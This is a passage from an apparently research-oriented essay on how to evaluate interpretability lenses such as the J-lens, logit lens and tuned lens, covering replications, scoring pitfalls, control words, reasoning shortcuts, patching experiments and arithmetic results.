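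- **Keeping only the largest entries.** When the researcher kept the largest 1% of entries in the J-lens matrix and set the rest to zero, the J-lens suddenly won at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five entries were now only filler, such as commas and spaces, and just nine different tokens ever came first across the 60 prompts. The surviving entries belonged to two coordinates of the residual stream that are known to take extreme values in GPT-2.
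- **Skipping early positions.** Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the fit improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. It still lost at every layer.
- **A larger model.** On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the J-lens lost at 22 of 23 layers. At the other, the two median ranks were 220 and 221. The researcher concluded that the gap on future tokens widens with scale, but the figures don't support this. The gap on the medium model ran from 5.0 to 7.3 nats, which is smaller than on the small model at every distance.

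In the experiment with the largest entries, a list of filler scored higher than a working lens because filler is often the correct next token. The researcher caught this scoring error by looking at the words and counting how many different ones came first.

Recovery tests are less exposed to this error because nobody chooses a comma as an expected concept, but they are still open to a milder version. A lens that favours common tokens will do better on items with common answers, such as "big" or "dog", than on items with less common ones, such as "photosynthesis". If a model's last step adds a fixed amount, the tester can subtract it. Gong and colleagues address another source of uneven scores by comparing only directions, so that a token doesn't score higher for having a long vector in the unembedding.

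The GPT-2 result is much weaker evidence against the J-lens than its title of failed replication suggests. It measures how well a lens predicts the text, and Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens is the worst of their three lenses at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The main GPT-2 result therefore agrees with the paper it was meant to test. The experiment on future tokens comes closer to what the J-lens is supposed to capture, but it scores the words that follow in one text, while the lens describes what an activation tends to make the model say across many texts. The researcher ran none of the six prompt sets.

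The GPT-2 results also may not generalise to other models. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement. Skipping early positions had a large effect, so the fit depended heavily on a detail of the method, and the researcher could not determine the right setting from the gradient checks. The four incorrect constructions in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* were also wrong because of details like this.

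Other replications, on larger models, have gone better. The tutorial's J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. I think the GPT-2 attempt shows that the J-lens is a poor predictor of what GPT-2 writes. It doesn't show whether the lens can recover unspoken concepts from a model that small, or whether such a model computes many of them.

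### Which words count

A strict test counts only one token as correct, which can make a lens look worse than it is. If the expected word is "fame" and the readout contains "celebrity", the score is zero, though most people would say the lens had found the concept. The score can also depend on a leading space, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without one. The tutorial tracks only the version with the space, and cautions that it can sit at around rank 4 while the version without it is already first.

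Translation adds to the difficulty. On a French prompt asking for the season after summer, the tutorial's J-lens ranked "autumn" as high as ninth. The French answer, "automne", follows an apostrophe in this prompt, so it has no space before it and is a single token. But the tutorial tracked the form with a space, which the vocabulary splits, and followed only the first piece, "autom". That piece never ranked near the top, so a tester who tracked it would have recorded a miss. The model's top prediction was "année" (year), at 67%, while "automne" had only 2%. A test restricted to questions the model answers correctly would have dropped this prompt.

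The obvious fix is to accept several words for each concept. Testers must then write the list before they see any readouts, and accept the same number of words for any control. A concept with five acceptable words has about five times as many chances to appear by luck as a concept with one.

Fragments create the opposite error, where a lens is credited with recovering more than it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that if only "photo" is visible, a reader can't tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or another word that starts the same way. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a prompt describes the edge of an object whose gravity traps light, and the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. That word fits "black hole" but would fit "black coffee" equally well.

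They also found that a model given the original prompt and the correct first token completed the whole concept 89.9% of the time. Completing fragments this way is useful for generating candidates, but the prompt supplies much of the information. A person who sees "black" in the readout of a question about gravity will also complete it as "black hole". Counting the fragment as a recovery would credit the lens with something the reader worked out from the question. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by using only single-token concepts, so their scores don't measure how a lens performs on longer ones.

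### Small samples and selected versions

With 103 prompts and a recovery rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the prompts are split by subject or difficulty, the margin for each group is larger. The tutorial's poetry scores, 0.039 for the J-lens and 0.031 for the logit lens, are too close together and too near zero to rank the two lenses reliably.

Comparing lenses on the same prompts is more precise than these margins suggest if the tester reports how often the lenses disagree. Suppose one lens recovers eight more concepts than another. If they disagree on 12 items and the better lens recovers the concept in 10 of them, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If they disagree on 40 and the better lens recovers the concept in 24, it would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Each lens's overall recovery rate could be the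 same in both cases.

Lenses being compared should also differ only in the feature under test. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of released lenses, mostly meets this standard. It has a J-lens and an R-lens for each of eight models, from 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. Both lenses in a pair use the same 25 prompts, target layer and skipped positions, so any difference in their readouts comes from the rules for the backward pass.

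The exceptions are two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The developers tried several versions of the R-lens on each and released the one with the best readouts, but they did not do the same for the J-lens. They also report the R-lens's largest advantage on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the search used the same prompts as the final test, some of that advantage could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, since a similar search on the smaller Qwen model produced no advantage. The usual remedy is to choose the version using half of the prompts and report its score on the other half.

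In comparisons between models, a change in the final decoding step can also look like a change in what the model computes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies one lens, fitted to the base version of Olmo 3 7B, to later versions of the same model. A word's rank depends on the activations, the final normalization and the unembedding, and further training can change all three. The study therefore checks how much the ranks depend on the decoder used after the lens.

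### Control words and matched prompts

A recovery rate means little unless we know how often the same words appear when they shouldn't. The simplest check is to score each prompt against the expected words from other prompts. If the lens returns "Italy" on the question about currency, the tester also checks for "restaurant", "seven" and "fame", which should almost never appear. Unlike a random shuffle, this control uses real readouts, so it will catch a lens that favours certain words regardless of the input.

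Unrelated control words can't show whether the lens has picked up the answer or only the topic. The prompt about the fourth planet from the Sun contains "planet" and "Sun", which might bring up the names of several planets even if the model hasn't worked out which one is meant. "Restaurant" would still be absent, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. "Jupiter" is a better control because it shares the topic. If "Mars" reaches the top ten on nearly every prompt that calls for Mars and on few that call for another planet, the readout reflects the particular question. If it appears almost as often on both, the lens has mostly picked up the topic.

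Gong and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 prompt pairs. The two prompts in each pair ask for the same relation but need different intermediate concepts. The researchers kept the list of candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced one prompt's activation with its partner's, which shifted the ranking towards the partner's concept. A fixed preference for certain words could not produce that shift. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* takes a simpler approach, adding a set of control words, recreated from Gurnee and colleagues' set, to its words about evaluation.

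All these controls depend on the expected word being correct. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never represent the concept that a prompt seems to require. In one experiment, they avoided this problem by splitting words that the model normally reads as single tokens, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", so the correct answer was certain because the word was in the input. Their method used the model's later activations to identify the original word among 500 candidates, and succeeded 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. Methods that used only the vectors for the pieces succeeded at most 66.8% of the time. This is a good check on whether a method can represent a whole word, but finding a word that the model has just read is easier than finding one it had to infer.

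## How one can know that a concept was computed

A lens's recovery rate depends on how often the model computes the expected concept as well as on how well the lens reads it. Suppose a lens recovers 60 of 100 expected concepts. If the model computed all 100, the lens missed 40. If the model computed only 65 and reached its other answers another way, the lens missed five. Two lenses can still be compared on the same prompts, because both read the same activations, but estimating how much a lens misses requires knowing how many of the expected concepts the model computed.

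### What a correct answer shows

The simplest check is whether the model gets the answer right. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* filters its multihop and multilingual prompts this way. But a model may reach the right answer without the intermediate step, as with the red fourth planet. One of the paper's prompts is "The capital of the country where sushi originated is". Researchers call the middle entity, Japan, the bridge, and they call a direct link from sushi to Tokyo a shortcut.

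Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to measure how often models succeed when no shortcut is available. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because text about Johansson often mentions the United States, or because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries.

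To rule out the direct link, the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and kept a question only if its starting entity and its answer never appeared in the same document. To rule out guessing, they also asked each question with only "the person" in place of the starting entity, and dropped it if the model still answered correctly. They scored each model only on questions where it got both separate facts right, and excluded replies that wrote out the bridge first.

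The researchers tested 41 models on the final set of 7,232 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the two facts correctly 8.4% of the time and GPT-4o 7.6%. The two models succeeded 82.6% and 84.5% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% of the time when it was a year. Years make up 6,975 of the questions and countries only 166, so the averages mostly reflect performance on years. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning, so the questions were not too hard.

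Yang and colleagues then built a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. Success rates on this set were about three times as high. They also checked an older set of questions about celebrities against one public corpus. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. This was true of every question about the capital of a celebrity's country.

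Most multihop prompts for lenses would probably fail the same check. Sushi and Tokyo must appear together in many documents, as must Mars and the colour red. The model could therefore take a shortcut, but that doesn't show that it does. Facts that often appear together also tend to be well known, which may make them easier to combine, so some of the threefold gap could come from genuine two-step reasoning on easier questions. The high success rate with countries is also reassuring for prompts whose expected word is "Italy" or "Japan", but I would be more suspicious of a lens test whose expected words were years.

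Newer models still have trouble combining facts silently. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning turned off. They combined two facts from memory in only 37% to 64% of cases, and four or more facts in at most 12%, although they knew every fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models combined up to three of them at least 94% of the time. A tester who wants the model to compute the bridge could therefore put the facts in the prompt, but the bridge would then no longer be an unspoken concept.

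Training models on invented facts is a cleaner way to rule out shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used made-up facts that never appeared together in training, so the models could not have learned a direct link. They answered single-fact questions well, and they also answered two-step questions well when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy on two-step questions was no better than chance. Models may still chain facts silently in other cases, since they may store facts from a short burst of extra training differently from facts learned throughout their main training. Yang and colleagues found a few successes in OLMo 7B, a small model whose complete training data they could search. Among 110 cases where it learned both facts, it answered the combined question at some point in 13, and in 12 of those it had learned the separate facts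 first.

### Cheaper checks for shortcuts

Searching billions of documents or training a model on invented facts is a lot of work for a lens benchmark. A common alternative is to delete the starting entity from the question and see whether the answer changes. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) applied this check to 82,020 two-step questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" without the song title, it is relying on the rest of the question. But the check can't detect a direct link from the song to Ono that skips John Lennon, because deleting the title breaks that link too.

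Another check is to replace the starting entity with one that has a different bridge. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found that its base model kept the original answer on 7.9% of questions after such a replacement. Excluding those questions lowered the model's accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.74, so fixed guesses explain little of its success. But a model that links sushi directly to Tokyo may also link pizza directly to Rome, so it could pass this check too without computing the bridge.

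The same paper shows that a model can know a fact and still not produce the bridge where a tester expects it. Qwen2.5-7B could name who wrote each of 1,302 works. The logit lens placed the author in its top ten for 78% of them at the end of a prompt saying that the work "was written by". In a sentence about where "the person who wrote" the work died, the lens placed the author in its top ten at the end of the title for at most 0.1% of the works at any layer from 8 to 26. The model still answered 27% of 758 two-step questions correctly. When the researchers replaced the activation at layer 8 with one recorded while the model read the author's name, accuracy rose to 39%.

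The improvement suggests that the model often had no usable representation of the author, rather than one that a weak lens failed to detect. A recovery test restricted to correct answers would still count each missing author as a failure of the lens, even if the model had reached the answer by a shortcut and never computed the author. We can't say how many of the correct answers were reached this way, because the logit lens reads middle layers poorly and the author could have appeared at a later token.

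Filtering by correct answers can also discard valid items. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites analyses in which a model retrieved the right bridge but its later layers often failed to use it. The lens could correctly detect the concept on such a prompt, but the filter would remove the item because the final answer was wrong.

Shortcuts also complicate comparisons between models. The interventions in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggest that direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. A lens may score higher on a large model than on a small one because it reads the large model better or because the large model computes the bridge more often.

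The filter is even less informative if the model can write before answering. *MicroLens* (2026) had Gemma-3-4B-it answer 400 questions step by step and kept the 258 that the model got right. It then checked whether a lens ranked the right answer first even before the written reasoning began, with a plausible wrong answer as a control. On one group of puzzles, the logit lens ranked the right answer first 7% of the time and the J-lens 5%, while the wrong answer came first 16% to 20% of the time. The model presumably worked out the answers to these puzzles in its written reasoning.

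### Prompts with no correct answer

Association and poetry prompts can't be filtered this way. The passage about the woman whom strangers film in the shop ends with a full stop, and almost any sentence could follow it. A couplet whose first line ends in "fog" could end in "dog", "log" or "jog". If the lens doesn't show "dog", the model may have planned another rhyme or none.

A tester could let the model finish the couplet and keep the item only if the couplet ends in "dog". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes its expected words from the model's own answers in another experiment, where the model silently picks an item from a category and names it later. With poetry, this check ensures that the model eventually reached the word, but not that it had already chosen the word by the end of the first line, where the tester applies the lens.

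For association prompts, the tester could ask the model what the passage is about. A reply of "fame" would show that the model can infer the theme, but not that "fame" should have been in the readout when nobody asked, because the question may change what the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a past-tense passage and asked it for the next word. It chose a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens lists. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model read the same passage.

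### Changing an intermediate value without the lens

Better evidence comes from intervening on the supposed intermediate concept, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant", but with a method that does not depend on the lens. Otherwise an error in the lens could affect both the reading and the check. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has expected intermediate values of 21 and 42. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49.

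At the last token of the prompt, none of the three numbers is near the top of the J-lens list in the first third of the network. They then rise together until around layer 71, on a scale of 0 to 100, where their ranks separate. They reach the top in the order a person would calculate them: 21 first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 near the output.

The order alone is weak evidence. *Layer-Order Inversion* argues that an apparent sequence of steps in fact chains can arise because some entities are simply more likely than others to be readable at a given token. So the researchers tested each value by patching, which means replacing or adjusting an activation and letting the model continue. To replace 21 with 30, for example, the procedure is as follows:

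1. Run the model on many prompts in which the first sum is 30, and average their activations at one layer.
2. Do the same with many prompts in which the first sum is 21.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Add the difference to the activation on the original prompt, at that layer only, and let the model finish.

If the model uses the first sum from that layer on, its answer should move from 49 towards 67 (30 × 2 + 7). The researchers repeated this for each layer and many replacement values. The averages come from prompts labelled by their arithmetic, so they don't depend on the J-lens or the unembedding.

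| Value | Where the J-lens ranks it first | Where patching changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | The final layers | The last few layers |

The difference between two averages can contain more than the value we wanted to change. Prompts whose first sum is 30 tend to have larger final answers than those whose first sum is 21, so adding the difference might push the model towards a larger answer without passing through the multiplication. That kind of push should work best near the output, where patching 49 works, but patching 21 had no effect there or in the earlier layers. I find this convincing evidence that the model computed 21 and then used it. However, this is only one arithmetic prompt, which is far from showing that the model computes the expected concept on every item in a benchmark.

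*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested fact chains by giving Gemma-2-27B lists that paired cities with their countries' capitals but never named a country. The correct continuation after "Oshawa" is "Ottawa", and the paper presents evidence that the model first forms a representation of Canada. This agrees with the high success rate Yang and colleagues found when the bridge was a country.

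### The parts of the sum that the lens did not name

Gurnee and colleagues also mapped how the steps of the same sum affect each other, this time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how strongly each part of a computation affects later parts. Its nodes were J-lens vectors, each labelled with a word or number. At each layer and token, another node held the part of the activation that the J-lens vectors didn't account for. They then tested the graph by swapping the activation's components along pairs of J-lens vectors.

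As expected, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The same number led to different answers depending on the step it replaced, so the model was doing further arithmetic on it, not just copying it to the output.

The multiplication appeared as the node "doubled" rather than the number 2, and that node fed into 42. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. A tester who expected the word "two" would have recorded a miss, although the lens had found the operation the model was using.

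The lens showed the result of the first addition but little of how the model did it. In the graph, 21 received some input from a node for seventeen and some from the unnamed remainder at that token, but nothing from 4. Swapping either 17 or 4 for another number had essentially no effect on the answer. The researchers conclude that this addition takes place outside the J-space. But they made the swaps only in the upper half of the network, so they would have seen the same result if the model had finished the addition lower down.

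The result for the last addition was in between. Replacing 7 with another number made the matching answer considerably more likely, but 49 still ranked first. Across the whole graph, most of the influence on the output passed through the unnamed remainders. The J-lens can therefore recover every number a tester would write down for this prompt and still miss most of the computation.

### Networks with a known algorithm

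Even when patching succeeds, the model may have another route to the same answer. We can be sure of the algorithm only if someone built it into the network. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, does this by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. Every variable in the program then has a known place in the network's activations, so if a method fails to find one, the fault is in the method.

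Researchers can also train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, so that its weights come from training rather than a compiler. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using an approach inspired by the earlier InterpBench project. Their network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name "Mary". Because they knew which connections between its parts carried out the task, they could score a method on how well it separated those connections from the rest. They could not do this for the benchmark's four ordinary language models, because nobody knows the right set of connections or the best achievable score for those models.

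For ordinary models, the benchmark relies on patching instead. One part tests whether methods can find a causal variable, which is a quantity in a proposed account of how the model does the task. In the sum 12 + 9, the variable might be the 1 carried from the units to the tens. A method proposes a place in the activations for this variable, and the test copies the contents of that place from a run on a different sum into the run on 12 + 9. If the other sum is 12 + 7, which has no carry, the model should now answer 11. This answer is wrong for both sums, so it is good evidence that the copied part holds the carry and nothing else.

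The proposed account could be wrong, because models don't have to add the way schoolchildren do. Gurnee and colleagues describe one feature that responds when a sum ends in 95, and another that responds when both numbers fall within certain ranges and contributes to an approximate total. A model that combines such features may never compute a carry. Mueller and colleagues also require that a model do the task reasonably well before anyone searches it for the task's variables. GPT-2 Small got 92% of the name sentences right but none of the additions, so searching it for the carry would be pointless.

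Distributed alignment search did best at finding causal variables. It uses labelled examples to learn which part of an activation matches a given variable. Sparse autoencoder features, which are learned without such labels, did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. The result favours methods that start with a definition of the target, which an overseer looking for an unknown problem cannot supply.

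Compiled networks have another drawback for testing lenses. Suppose we compiled a program that turns "the country shaped like a boot" into Italy and then Italy into "euro". We would know for certain that the network computed Italy. But the J-lens looks for words that an activation makes the network more likely to output, and this network can never output "Italy". The lens would probably show "euro" and miss Italy. In a large language model, the same lens might find Italy because the model has learned to use the word in thousands of other contexts.

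The networks whose algorithms are known with the most certainty are therefore a poor guide to how well a lens works on large models. They are better suited to testing patching and other methods that don't depend on words. Models trained to misbehave in a known way are closer to the systems overseers care about, since they start as ordinary language models, but their developers know only what behaviour they trained in, not how the model produces it.

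## Ranking of the lenses, and results on fact chains and arithmetic

The J-lens scored higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six prompt sets in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the tuned lens came last. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper plots the scores in a chart and describes the J-lens's lead over the logit lens as modest on the multihop and association sets and substantial on the other four.

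Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice, and think it captures much of the same content as the J-lens in the layers where it works. In their experience, the tuned lens provided nothing useful that the other two lacked.

### The Mars prompt, layer by layer

The prompt about the colour of the fourth planet shows how the tuned lens falls behind. The table gives each lens's top-ranked word, with layers numbered from 0 to 100.

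| Layers | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to about 58 | "color" | "vah", "valea", "general" | "red" |
| About 58 to the last few | "Mars", then "red" | "Mars", then "red" | "red" |
| The last few | "red" | "red" | "red" |

Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of word the answer will be, then returns the most likely word of that kind at every layer.

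Ranking the answer first would not by itself lower the tuned lens's score much. If the score counts ranks up to 1,000 and only "red" comes ahead of "Mars", the lens still scores 0.90 on this prompt. It scores 0.67 with nine colours ahead of "Mars", and 0.33 with 99 other words ahead. A lens that scores badly on whole sets of prompts must therefore rank many of the expected concepts far down its lists.

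The J-lens and the logit lens both rank "Mars" first at some layer, so both get the maximum score. The J-lens also shows "color" in layers where the logit lens's output is meaningless, but this doesn't raise its score because the tester listed only "Mars" as the concept to find. Prompts like this one may explain why the J-lens's lead on the multihop set is modest.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and, separately, a face drawn in text characters. For each input, the J-lens returned a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens returned mostly noise until the last few layers.

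### Predicting the next word

The ranking reverses when the task is to predict what the model will write next. By KL divergence, the tuned lens is the best predictor at every depth, and the J-lens is the worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature of the J-lens rather than a defect.

A recovery test never counts the output word as a hit, so it favours lenses that aren't tied to the output. The tuned lens's last place therefore doesn't mean its developers fitted it badly.

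An overseer usually has less need to predict the next word, because running the model's remaining layers gives the exact answer. A predictive lens is more useful to researchers who want to know how early a prediction forms.

Whether the J-lens or the logit lens does better on this measure also varies between models. *JLence* counted how often each lens's top word matched the model's own prediction. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens was ahead at layer 19, with 11% against 3%. On the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens was ahead in layers 19 to 26, with 11% to 14% against 6% to 8%, but the logit lens overtook it near the output.

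Those results seem to conflict with the ones for Sonnet, though the measures differ. KL divergence compares whole distributions, so a lens can match the model's top word more often and still have a worse KL if it gives high probability to wrong words the rest of the time. Both lenses are also poor predictors at these layers, missing the model's prediction in more than 85% of cases.

### Where the lenses agree

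Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with each other on ordinary text. They measured how often two lenses ranked the same word first, and the cosine similarity between their vectors for the same word, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Up to about layer 33, no two lenses agreed on their readouts. The J-lens vectors were nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses. The logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors had a cosine similarity of around 0.9, but their readouts still differed because the tuned lens adds a fixed vector to every input.

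Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine similarity between J-lens and logit lens vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses' top words still rarely matched. A cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of one vector's squared length perpendicular to the other, which is enough to reorder a list of many thousands of words. Layers 38 to 58 were also where the J-lens most often showed concepts that the logit lens missed.

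From about layer 62 to layer 92, the logit lens began to show useful concepts, and its readouts moved steadily closer to the J-lens's. The tuned lens's readouts remained different from both. In the last few layers, all three converged on the model's next token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the J-lens and the logit lens must agree at the last layer because the Jacobian from that layer to itself is the identity matrix.

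Someone who reads only the upper layers can therefore use the logit lens, which needs no fitting, and often lose little. The J-lens is worth fitting mainly for reading the lower-middle layers. But its advantage there can't fully explain its lead on the four sets where that lead was substantial. The score takes a concept's best rank at any layer, so the logit lens must have ranked many of those concepts poorly in the upper layers as well.

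### Fact chains before the J-lens

Researchers were looking for the middle step of fact chains before 2026. *Hopping Too Late*, from 2024, reported that models tend to identify the middle entity in their early layers and solve the rest of the question in later ones. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which *J-Space* cites as a forerunner, traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

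Gurnee and colleagues credit earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used Jacobians to build a separate map for each relation. A map for "plays the instrument", for example, turns "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". To use such a map, a researcher must already know which relation the model is applying. The J-lens has one map per layer for all relations, so it can show "Mars" to someone who doesn't know the prompt is about planets. Researchers can also swap its vectors to test whether the model uses the middle step.

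The J-lens is still restricted to single tokens, which matters for fact chains because many names are longer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 126 multihop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts but got sharply worse as concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens, which handles whole words, performed about equally well at every length. On single-token concepts, it was slightly behind the J-lens in this test and slightly ahead in another with 50 concepts, so neither has a clear advantage.

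Gong and colleagues developed another way around the limit, the Concept Lens. It takes word fragments from an existing lens, uses them and the prompt to propose whole phrases, then ranks those phrases and ordinary tokens together by how well they match the activation. They applied it to five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It needs much less preparation than the template lens, but it can recover only the phrases it proposes.

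### Fact chains on open models

The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* gives scores for a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. On the multihop set, the J-lens scored 0.530 and the logit lens 0.262. The tutorial didn't test a tuned lens. It fitted the J-lens on 100 Wikipedia passages, which took about 11 hours on a laptop.

If the scores count ranks up to 1,000 and every concept ranked within the top 1,000, they correspond to typical ranks of about 26 for the J-lens and 164 for the logit lens. The J-lens's advantage would then be large, but a reader of top-ten lists would still miss many of the concepts. This may be partly because a model this small probably fails to compute some of them.

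*J-Space* also ran the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, and the result fits the pattern in Claude, where the J-lens finds the middle entity earlier but the logit lens eventually finds it too. On Gemma, the J-lens was about five layers ahead, and by layer 25 its list had already shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

*JLence* used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and mostly tracked the answer, "Paris", rather than the middle entity, "France". In the table, rank 0 means first place.

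| Model | Rank of "Paris" with the J-lens | Rank with the logit lens in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 to 4 in layers 7 to 13 | 173 to 7,962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 to 61 in layers 8 to 10 | 50,000 to 120,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | About 89 in layers 7 and 8 | 5,000 to 192,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000 to 150,000 |

The gap between the lenses is very large, but the prompt is a poor test of two-step reasoning. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model can link the two directly without using France as an intermediate step. The order in which the words appear doesn't show whether the model used that step. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" came first at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose. In Gemma 2 9B, "France" ranked just below "Paris" in layers 25 to 40, so the two words were visible together.

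*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes how both the middle entity and the answer could score highly without the model going from one to the other. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general representation of Frenchness with the fact that the answer should be a capital, which would give both "France" and "Paris" high scores. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely in Claude because swapping the middle entity takes effect earlier than swapping the answer, but *JLence*'s readouts can't rule it out in Gemma.

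*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* covers larger open models. The R-lens beat the J-lens on all but the smallest models, by a margin that grew with model size. On the prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens did at layer 14.

The R-lens's developers estimated how early any lens could find such concepts. For each category, such as athletes, they trained linear probes to tell ten concepts apart and found the first layer where the probes were at least 99% accurate. The R-lens consistently came closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, it found the concepts before that layer, so the layer is only a rough estimate of the earliest possible.

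The developers conclude that the J-lens's junk output at early layers comes from the lens, not from a lack of readable concepts in the model. The sushi example supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model has begun to reason about the question at layer 2. The model could be doing an automatic lookup, as when it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan" before it has enough information to determine which facts it will need.

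The gap between the J-lens and the logit lens also depends on how a model stores its intermediate results. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. One prompt required a model to keep a sport in mind without naming it. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the sport a score of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation with scores around 0.001. But in another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, though weakly, and the J-lens only made it stand out more. The J-lens has less to correct when a model's intermediate activations are already close to the form the unembedding takes as input.

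### Arithmetic

The tutorial's J-lens scored 0.638 on the order-of-operations set, and its logit lens scored 0.242. The gap is wider than on the multihop set, which was also true in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues give an example from a related task, in which Sonnet computes 3² − 2 internally while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven". The logit lens also showed "nine" and "seven", but not "arithmetic" or "math". The tuned lens showed "nine" at some layers, but ranked it below its predictions of the output. Since both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "nine", this example doesn't explain the wide gap on the order-of-operations set.

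Yan and colleagues provide a clue about where the J-lens's advantage comes from. They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B using only some of the position pairs it normally averages over. The table gives their count of the combinations of layer and position that showed the expected concept.

| Position pairs used to build the lens | Multihop | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Same position only | 13.3 | 12.8 |
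| Different positions only | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| Strongest 10% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Effects on later positions seem to matter for fact chains but not for arithmetic. Removing them lowered the multihop count by a fifth and left the arithmetic count unchanged. Removing same-position effects halved the arithmetic count and did not lower the multihop count. This may be because a model looks up facts about an entity where it reads the name and uses them later, but does much of a sum at the position where it needs the result. The figures come from one model and have no error bars, so the pattern needs checking on other models.

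Arithmetic scores need more caution than fact-chain scores because there are few small numbers. Suppose every expected value is a single digit, and a lens detects only that the model is doing arithmetic. If the lens ranks the ten digits first in random order, every expected value will be in its top ten, even though it detected none of the results. With ranks counted up to 1,000, it would score about 0.78 on average, higher than the tutorial's J-lens.

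The J-lens does better than that on at least some sums, such as (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, where patching confirmed the order of its readouts. To show that this holds across a whole set, a tester could check how often the lens ranks the right number above its neighbours.

Gurnee and colleagues used a measure like this when they asked models to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. Whenever the J-lens ranked a number first, they checked whether it matched the true count, so wrong numbers counted against it. On Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct numbers ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how they worded the instruction. In one example with Sonnet, the line had 40 characters and the J-lens showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Some of the errors may come from the model rather than the lens, since silent counting is hard and some instructions were vague.

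The vocabulary limits these tests too. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that many models read numbers one digit at a time, although they probably have a single direction for a value like twenty-two. The J-lens has no vector for "22" on those models, so a tester has to choose sums with single-digit intermediate values or look for number words.

Even number words may be a poor match for what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly activations aligned with the J-lens vectors for countries, months, animals and number words, and found the weakest alignment for number words. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that doesn't align with the vectors for those words.

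## Results on other languages, misspellings, implied themes and rhymes

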